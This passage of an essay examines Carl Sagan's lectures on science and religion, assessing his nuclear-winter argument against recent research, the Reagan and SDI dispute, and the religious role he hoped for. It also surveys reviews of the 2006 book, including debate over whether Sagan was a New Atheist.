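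Sagan was partly right about ultraviolet light. He blamed the fireballs for the damage to the ozone layer, but modern models also include the soot, which heats the stratosphere and speeds up the loss. After a war between the United States and Russia, global ozone losses would peak at about 75 per cent. Yet Xu and colleagues calculate that this war would reduce deaths from skin cancer, because the smoke would block so much sunlight in the first years. The smaller war between India and Pakistan would cause up to 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century. Neither effect is large compared with the deaths from famine, and both calculations leave out changes in people's behaviour, such as staying indoors.

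All these results assume a quantity of soot high in the atmosphere, and scientists now disagree about that assumption. The US Congress ordered a review of the subject, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well but the fires poorly. Nobody has good data on how much burnable material a modern city contains, how fire behaves in rubble, what the smoke consists of or how much of it rain would wash out. Cities that burned in the past may be poor guides because building materials have changed.

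The committee also noted that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than anyone could now fire. The largest of its four scenarios uses 2,000 warheads. That is still within the range in which Sagan expected a nuclear winter, so the question remains relevant despite the reductions in warheads since 1985.

Ross points out that the scientists divide by employer. Those at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling. Those at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, mostly doubt that enough soot would rise high enough to cause it. He suspects the laboratories of protecting a strategy that depends on the ability to strike first, since striking first would make no sense if the attacker's own harvests then failed. He may be right about their motives, but a scientist's politics are not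 evidence of how high smoke would rise, and there were political aims on both sides. Sagan wanted smaller arsenals as much as Teller wanted larger ones.

Better measurements would help settle the dispute. *COMBUST* (2025), a set of maps estimating the burnable material in buildings across the contiguous United States, begins to fill one of the gaps. In CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), a Stanford lecture announcement, Sagan's former student and co-author Brian Toon complains that there are no measurements of smoke from burning buildings. He adds that no federal agency has set up the research programme that the National Academies recommended. The National Academies also want different teams to run their models on the same scenarios to find out where their results differ. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027, and Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection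 of papers from a scientists' disarmament organisation, describes the panel's work as still in progress.

Even the famine after the larger war would not cause extinction, since more than a billion people would survive it. In his talk to the doctors, Sagan cited an international study's estimate that the planet could feed about a tenth of its 1985 population if trade stopped and farmers lost their outside supplies of fuel, fertiliser and seed. If farming disappeared as well and people lived by hunting and gathering, it could feed about 50 million. These figures ignore deaths from blast, fallout, cold and disease, so the real number could be lower, but for the species to end, people would have to die out everywhere, including on islands in the Southern Hemisphere.

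Few people who have looked at the question since the 1980s think nuclear war is likely to cause human extinction. RAND researchers who studied whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity considered nuclear war an unlikely route, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. A contributor to the online discussion *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* thinks that even a nuclear winter would be very unlikely to cause extinction directly. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* says that most of the danger nuclear war poses to humanity's long-term future is indirect. For instance, a war could wreck international cooperation or lead to the release of biological weapons among survivors with no defence against them.

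This weakens Sagan's first step but doesn't refute it. He needed extinction to be possible, and it still is, but his million-to-one comparison with a smaller war has to be multiplied by the probability of extinction, which now looks small and which nobody can measure. A preacher could use the lecture today without the claim about extinction, because starving billions of people who had no part in the war would be a crime by the standards of any major religion. However, the preacher would lose Sagan's reason for ranking nuclear war above every other issue.

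### Whether Reagan was right

Lefever objects that Sagan treated the arms race as a quarrel between two equally foolish governments. In his view, Sagan ignored Soviet superiority in arms and missiles and failed to see that Ronald Reagan's military build-up would force Moscow to change its policy. Sagan denounced the Strategic Defense Initiative ("Star Wars"), Reagan's 1983 programme for defence against nuclear missiles, but Lefever calls it "a major factor" in Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's decision to agree to reductions. He credits Reagan, rather than Gandhi or Martin Luther King, with bringing this about without a shot fired.

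Sagan dismissed concerns about superiority, telling the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that talk of an imbalance was "silly" because each side could destroy the other many times over and neither could prevent its own destruction by striking first. By the figures in his lecture, there were ten strategic weapons for every city on Earth, so a few thousand more would not have given either government anything new to destroy. Lefever could reply that a lead in missiles may still frighten allies or embolden a government in a crisis, which Sagan's arithmetic doesn't address.

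Sagan argued that any SDI shield would let some warheads through. If it stopped nine out of ten in a full Soviet attack, several hundred and perhaps a thousand would still arrive, about as many as his team thought could cause a nuclear winter. He also doubted that such a complicated system would work the first time, given how often rockets failed in the civilian space programme. He thought cutting the arsenals would do more good. Each side could get rid of 90 to 99 per cent of its weapons and still be able to retaliate, so deterrence would remain. Before the talk went to press, the space shuttle *Challenger* was lost and the reactor at Chernobyl exploded, though Soviet experts had put the chance of a meltdown there at one in ten thousand a year. Sagan added a note about both accidents.

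None of this fully answers Lefever's point, because a defence that would never have worked could still have worried Gorbachev enough to make him negotiate. Sagan could be right about the engineering even if Lefever is right about the bargaining.

The sequence of events partly supports each side. Gorbachev took SDI very seriously. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he offered deep cuts on condition that the Americans kept the programme in the laboratory. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement. In 1987 Gorbachev dropped the condition for medium-range missiles, and that December they signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of them. So SDI helped bring Gorbachev into negotiations but then delayed the deal. The American build-up was also well under way before he took office in March 1985, and his predecessors had not responded with similar concessions, which suggests the change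 of leader mattered a good deal. Gorbachev had his own reasons to want fewer weapons, including a failing economy and, after April 1986, Chernobyl. A defender of Reagan could say that American pressure helped make the economy fail, or was part of why the Politburo wanted a younger leader.

The best evidence would be Soviet records from 1985 to 1987 that show what Gorbachev and his colleagues expected SDI to do and which concessions they would have made without it. But even if the records fully supported Lefever, Sagan could still use the revolver analogy, in which hearing a click after pulling the trigger doesn't show that the chambers were empty. The Cold War's peaceful end is not enough to defend Reagan's policy. Lefever would also have to show that the chance of disaster along the way was low, which he doesn't attempt in his review.

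### Whether religions could do it

The last objection is practical. Sagan wanted religions to give people hope and make dissent respectable, but churches take no part in arms negotiations, and their members disagree about defence as much as everyone else does.

Sagan could have pointed to the pastoral letter on nuclear weapons that the Catholic bishops of the United States issued in May 1983, two years before his lectures. The bishops condemned attacks on civilian populations, opposed being the first to use nuclear weapons, and called for both superpowers to stop building new ones. They accepted deterrence only on strict conditions, as a step towards disarmament. The letter fits Sagan's hopes well, since a Catholic who opposed the arms race after 1983 could quote it. The bishops based their position mainly on the old Christian rule against killing the innocent in war, without making survival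 the supreme value. In 1984 the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, which advises the Pope, added a warning about nuclear winter.

The effect on policy is much harder to find. The American build-up and SDI both continued. The 1987 treaty came four years after the letter, but crediting the bishops with it would be at least as rash as crediting Reagan alone. A large nuclear freeze movement was active in the same years, so even a shift in Catholic opinion would be difficult to trace to the letter. The strongest evidence would be a record of an official or legislator changing a decision because of what a church had said.

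The year after the lectures, police arrested Sagan and 138 other people at a protest against nuclear testing in Nevada. Public health professionals, not clergy, had organised it. His main partnership with religious leaders was the Joint Appeal by Religion and Science for the Environment, which he chaired with James Parks Morton, the dean of the Episcopal cathedral of St John the Divine in New York. Weinstein notes in *Blinded by the Apocalypse* that by the time of their first joint effort, the Soviet Union was visibly crumbling and Sagan saw greenhouse gases as the more pressing worry. The appeal is good evidence that an agnostic astronomer and a dean could work together, but it is no evidence that such an alliance can reduce a nuclear arsenal.

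Sagan also did not think that believers had any special insight to contribute. When he accepted a peace award from a Jewish organisation, he told the Jewish Telegraphic Agency that Jews should put preventing nuclear war first "not because they are Jews but because they are human". The writer in Christianity Today disagreed with Sagan about nearly everything else but agreed with him in rejecting fatalism, calling it "wholly antibiblical" to conclude that Christians need do nothing.

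Governments were the most effective audience for the argument about neutral countries. In 2017, states without nuclear weapons secured a treaty at the United Nations prohibiting them, and Ross describes the danger to the world's climate as an important part of their case. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

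## How reviewers and later readers received the book

Penguin published the book on 6 November 2006, in the same season as *The God Delusion*, Richard Dawkins's attack on religious belief. Sam Harris had published *The End of Faith* in 2004, and Christopher Hitchens followed with *God Is Not Great* in 2007. Several of Sagan's reviewers wondered whether he belonged to this movement, which journalists called the New Atheism. On publication day Druyan spoke at a conference on science and religion. According to the programme in Edge's *Beyond Belief*, Dawkins spoke in the session before hers and Harris in the first session the next morning.

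Druyan gave political reasons for publishing. Bortz, in *Review of The Varieties of Scientific Experience*, quotes her on "a worldwide pandemic of extreme fundamentalist violence" and on "phony piety in public life" in the United States, where she thought the separation of church and state was eroding in government and in the classroom. She signed her introduction in March 2006, months before Dawkins's book came out, so she wasn't answering him. The introduction is gentler than these reasons might suggest. Sagan's "argument was not with God," she writes, but with people who thought they had nothing more to learn about the sacred. She recalls some of his debates with religious leaders ending in lasting friendships.

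The publisher, Penguin Random House, presents the book as combative, advertising Sagan's "prophetic vision of the tragic resurgence of fundamentalism", although none of the nine lectures has fundamentalism as its subject. The same page carries praise from Harris, who calls the book "a treasure of reason, compassion, and scientific awe", and from the novelist Kurt Vonnegut, who writes that he misses Sagan. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these are poor evidence of how readers in general received it.

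### The press and Sagan's colleagues

One of the first reviews, *Scientists on Religion* (Johnson, 2006) in Scientific American, covered Sagan's book alongside those of Dawkins and two scientists who believed in God, the astronomer Owen Gingerich and the geneticist Francis Collins. Johnson picked out Sagan's complaint that God had left so little evidence, when he could have hidden the equations of electromagnetism in Egyptian hieroglyphs. Johnson also noticed that Gingerich and Collins, in their 2006 books, both relied on the anthropic principle, which Sagan had criticised in his second lecture in 1985 as a retreat from Copernicus.

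Kirkus Reviews, an American book-trade magazine, ran a short review that is mostly summary. The reviewer called the book "a fitting memorial to one of the great popularizers of scientific thought" and enjoyed the exchanges with the audience. The Cornell Daily Sun, the student newspaper at Sagan's university, asked his old colleagues about him. Yervant Terzian, who had chaired his department, said that "Scientists have no problem if God is synonymous with the laws of nature". That is true of the God of Spinoza and Einstein, but the remark does not address the God discussed in most of the lectures.

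Bortz, a physicist who writes science books for young readers, emphasises that Sagan had many political allies whose motives were mainly religious, and says he studied sacred literature partly to work better with them. The comparison with Dawkins tends to hide this. Among the scientists and associates, Jon Lomberg, an artist who had worked with Sagan, gives the warmest verdict. In *Book Review*, he calls the book one of Sagan's "most powerful and important books" and recommends it as a case for science as a way of seeing the world. Lomberg was Sagan's friend, and he says little about whether the arguments work.

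### Was Sagan a New Atheist?

In a 2012 blog post, Jerry Coyne judged the book "as anti-religious as anything Dawkins or Hitchens ever published", if a bit softer in tone, and wondered why nobody had reviled Sagan for militant atheism. His readers offered several explanations, including Sagan's respectful manner, his refusal to call himself an atheist, and the lack of an internet where people could attack him. Hitchens had reprinted Sagan's "The God Hypothesis" in his 2007 anthology, *The Portable Atheist*.

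The New Testament scholar James McGrath came to nearly the opposite view. In Patheos' *From the Archives*, he writes that Sagan appreciates what religion has contributed to history in a way that Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett do not. He admires Sagan's approach so much that he is tempted to recommend "Saganism", an outlook open to both science and spirituality. He also thinks believers must face Sagan's question about why God is so clear in the Bible and so obscure in the world.

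Both men have evidence for their views, because they draw on different lectures. In the sixth, where the selection in Hitchens's anthology ends, Sagan finds every proof of God wanting. By the eighth, he is asking churches for help and crediting them with a part in ending slavery. Coyne is about right on the proofs, but his comparison leaves out Sagan's hopes for religion.

In *Best of Doublethink Flashback*, the conservative journalist Matthew Continetti (2007) criticizes both Sagan and the New Atheists. He says that Dawkins, Dennett and Harris "wear their boorishness as a badge of pride", and that Sagan at least had an open mind. But he accuses Sagan of having a religion of his own. Sagan defines superstition in the lectures as belief without evidence, yet according to his biographer Keay Davidson, he privately believed in wise and peaceful beings on other worlds, for whom there was no evidence.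 Continetti concludes that this belief was superstition by Sagan's own definition.

Sagan had anticipated this objection. In his novel *Contact*, published in the year of the lectures, an astronomer asks why God doesn't speak from the sky, and a preacher replies that a voice from the sky is exactly what she says she has found. Sagan also told the Glasgow audience to demand the most rigorous evidence about aliens because people care so much about the answer. Using a radio telescope to search for something one hopes to find is different from believing in it on faith, because the search may find nothing.

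Continetti's point about Sagan's optimism is better supported. On page 99 Sagan argues that life must start easily, because it appeared on Earth soon after the planet became habitable. Williams objects that this assumes life began by a natural process, which is the point in dispute between them. Even granting that assumption, the inference is weak. Intelligent life took about four billion years to develop here, so anyone able to ask how easily life starts probably lives on a planet where it started early, however rare such planets are. Sagan did admit that it is difficult to generalise from one case.

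Daniel Clendenin, a Christian reviewer, liked the lectures less than McGrath did. In Journey with Jesus' *Book Notes*, he describes them as "a brilliant version of science pitted against a ridiculous presentation of religion". He quotes Sagan asking whether a God in whose image humans are made has nostrils, and if so what he breathes (p. 122), and saying that a typical tenet of modern religion is that people with enough faith can levitate (p. 143). Clendenin is right to object to these unfair jabs.

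He also faults Sagan for ignoring serious Christian thinkers, and names five. Sagan could not have read the books on God by Collins and Gingerich, which came out two decades after the lectures. But the complaint is fair for the philosophers Alvin Plantinga and Richard Swinburne, who had published major work on the existence of God in the 1970s. Swinburne had also given Gifford Lectures at Aberdeen shortly before Sagan spoke in Glasgow.

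### Williams's case against Sagan on God

Williams wrote the longest of the reviews, in four parts. He accuses Sagan of "far-ranging ignorance of serious philosophical and theological scholarship" and goes through the lectures almost page by page.

Williams makes a sound early objection to Sagan's definition of superstition as "merely belief without evidence" (p. 1). He points out that every argument relies on rules of logic that nobody can prove without already using them, so by this definition everyone is superstitious. A member of the Glasgow audience had made much the same point. Sagan had quoted Bertrand Russell's view that it is undesirable to believe a proposition without any ground for thinking it true, and the questioner asked what ground there was for believing that. Sagan conceded that the question led to an infinite regress, and defended sceptical scrutiny because it "has worked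 so well in the past" (p. 249). Williams thinks this destroys Sagan's theory of knowledge. The objection does defeat the definition, but Russell's rule survives as practical advice, which people already follow in ordinary decisions such as buying a used car.

Williams also responds well to Sagan's talk of human insignificance. Sagan calls the Earth "tiny and insignificant" (p. 11) and places it in "the galactic boondocks" (p. 24). Williams replies that importance has nothing to do with size or position. Cars are bigger than people but not more important, and a person leaning against the wall matters as much as one in the middle of the room. He adds that medieval Christians did not regard the centre of the universe as a place of honour, since they put hell there and the heavens at the edge. Sagan was partly aware of this. He says on page 36 that the old picture put all the corruption of the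 universe on Earth, but then says that Copernicus "demoted" it.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks astronomy has shown that people don't matter. It is a weaker objection to Sagan's other point, that the God of Western theology seems to have been imagined by people who thought the world was small.

Williams criticizes Sagan's response to the first-cause argument, which was to ask who made God (p. 155). Williams says this question works only against the Hindu logician Udayana's version, in which everything has a cause (p. 153), so God would need one too. The usual Western version claims only that some things have causes, so it can end in something uncaused, and asking what caused that thing misses the argument. Williams is right on this point, and Sagan had set out both versions himself.

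Sagan asked why, if something can exist without a cause, it couldn't be the universe. Williams answers with Sagan's own remark that the laws of physics might have differed from place to place: "It need not have been" the way it is (p. 150). Williams reasons that if the natural world could have been otherwise, it doesn't exist by necessity, so it must depend on something else. But a universe could have been different and still have no cause. To rule that out, Williams needs Leibniz's premise that there is a sufficient reason for everything, and he doesn't defend it.

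He then says that the accelerating expansion of the universe leaves only models with a beginning. But the acceleration counts against only one model without a beginning, the oscillating universe, and others remain possible.

The dispute over religious experience is more evenly balanced. Williams replies to Sagan's comparison with flying saucers (p. 162) that the possibility of being wrong about an experience doesn't show that we are wrong. He borrows Swinburne's principle that we should take things to be as they seem until we have evidence against it, since otherwise we could never begin to believe anything. He also rejects the argument from drugs, because molecules in the brain are involved in smelling a rose too, and nobody concludes from this that roses don't exist.

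The rose example is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that brain chemistry proves an experience false, though Sagan said only that the experience "need not correspond to some external reality" (p. 163). Swinburne's principle helps Williams less than he thinks, because by the same principle we should believe people who report alien spacecraft until we find a reason for doubt. With religion there is an obvious reason, since people of different faiths report things that can't all be true. Williams argues that far more people have met God than have seen a flying saucer. That argument would be stronger if believers didn't usually learn from their religion what such a meeting is like.

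Williams is weakest where he offers evidence of his own. He says that God put the kind of evidence Sagan wanted (p. 166) into scripture as prophecies, and cites the mathematician Peter Stoner, who put the odds of one man fulfilling 48 Old Testament predictions by chance at 1 in 10¹⁵⁷. But the calculation addresses only chance. The Gospel writers knew the predictions and believed Jesus was the Messiah, so they had a reason to tell his life in a way that matched. A law of motion in the Book of Exodus would not have this weakness, because any reader could test it.

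Sagan also regretted that nobody had continued the Victorian scientist Francis Galton's attempts to test prayer with statistics (p. 177). Williams reports that researchers had since done so, with results he thinks are awkward for Sagan. In one trial of 393 heart patients, those whom Christians prayed for had fewer complications, and a 2007 analysis of 17 studies found a positive effect overall. Williams doesn't mention Herbert Benson's trial of about 1,800 heart-bypass patients, the largest of its kind, which found no benefit in 2006.

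Despite all this, Williams likes Sagan. He calls the lectures "a welcome break" from the New Atheists and praises Sagan for trying to be fair. He ends by quoting the passage on informed worship and says he wholeheartedly agrees with it.

### The nuclear lecture in the reviews

Most reviewers said little about "Crimes Against Creation," the lecture on nuclear war. Kirkus gives it one sentence, which says that the lectures "end on a sober note" with nuclear war, though a ninth lecture follows. The Cornell Daily Sun includes nuclear annihilation in a list of topics. Coyne's short post is about something else, and Continetti mentions nuclear winter only as part of Sagan's politics. Clendenin mentions the bomb to argue that science is limited, because it enables people to build one but can't settle whether they should use it.

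Bortz was an exception. He thought the lecture showed Sagan "at his most passionate and provocative", and reminded readers that people had both praised and attacked Sagan for using a speculative theory to support a political agenda. Overbye spent a few paragraphs on it in the New York Times. McGrath called the passage on fundamentalists and Armageddon a key moment in the book, and went further than Sagan by imagining a leader who would willingly push the button.

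Only Lefever made the lecture his main complaint. He had been arguing about its subject since at least 1982, when he edited *The Apocalyptic Premise*. The other reviewers' lack of interest probably has more to do with when the book appeared than with the lecture itself. By 2006 the Cold War had been over for fifteen years, and Druyan and her publisher had both presented the book as a contribution to the argument about religion.

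### Later readers

Later admirers have mostly read it the same way. In 2013 a caller to a radio programme asked the critic Maria Popova for a good book on science and religion. Popova replied on her website, The Marginalian, that Sagan's was the best on the subject "by far". She quotes extensively from the first three lectures, the ninth, and the audience's questions, but leaves out the nuclear lecture. She values Sagan's humility about how much people don't know, and his belief that the search matters more than reaching a final answer.

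Lomberg recommends an essay by the Canadian author John Robert Colombo that compares Sagan's lectures with those of William James, which inspired the book's title. Scholars also continue to study Sagan's ideas about religion, as in Halverson's 2026 article on him as a theorist of religion.
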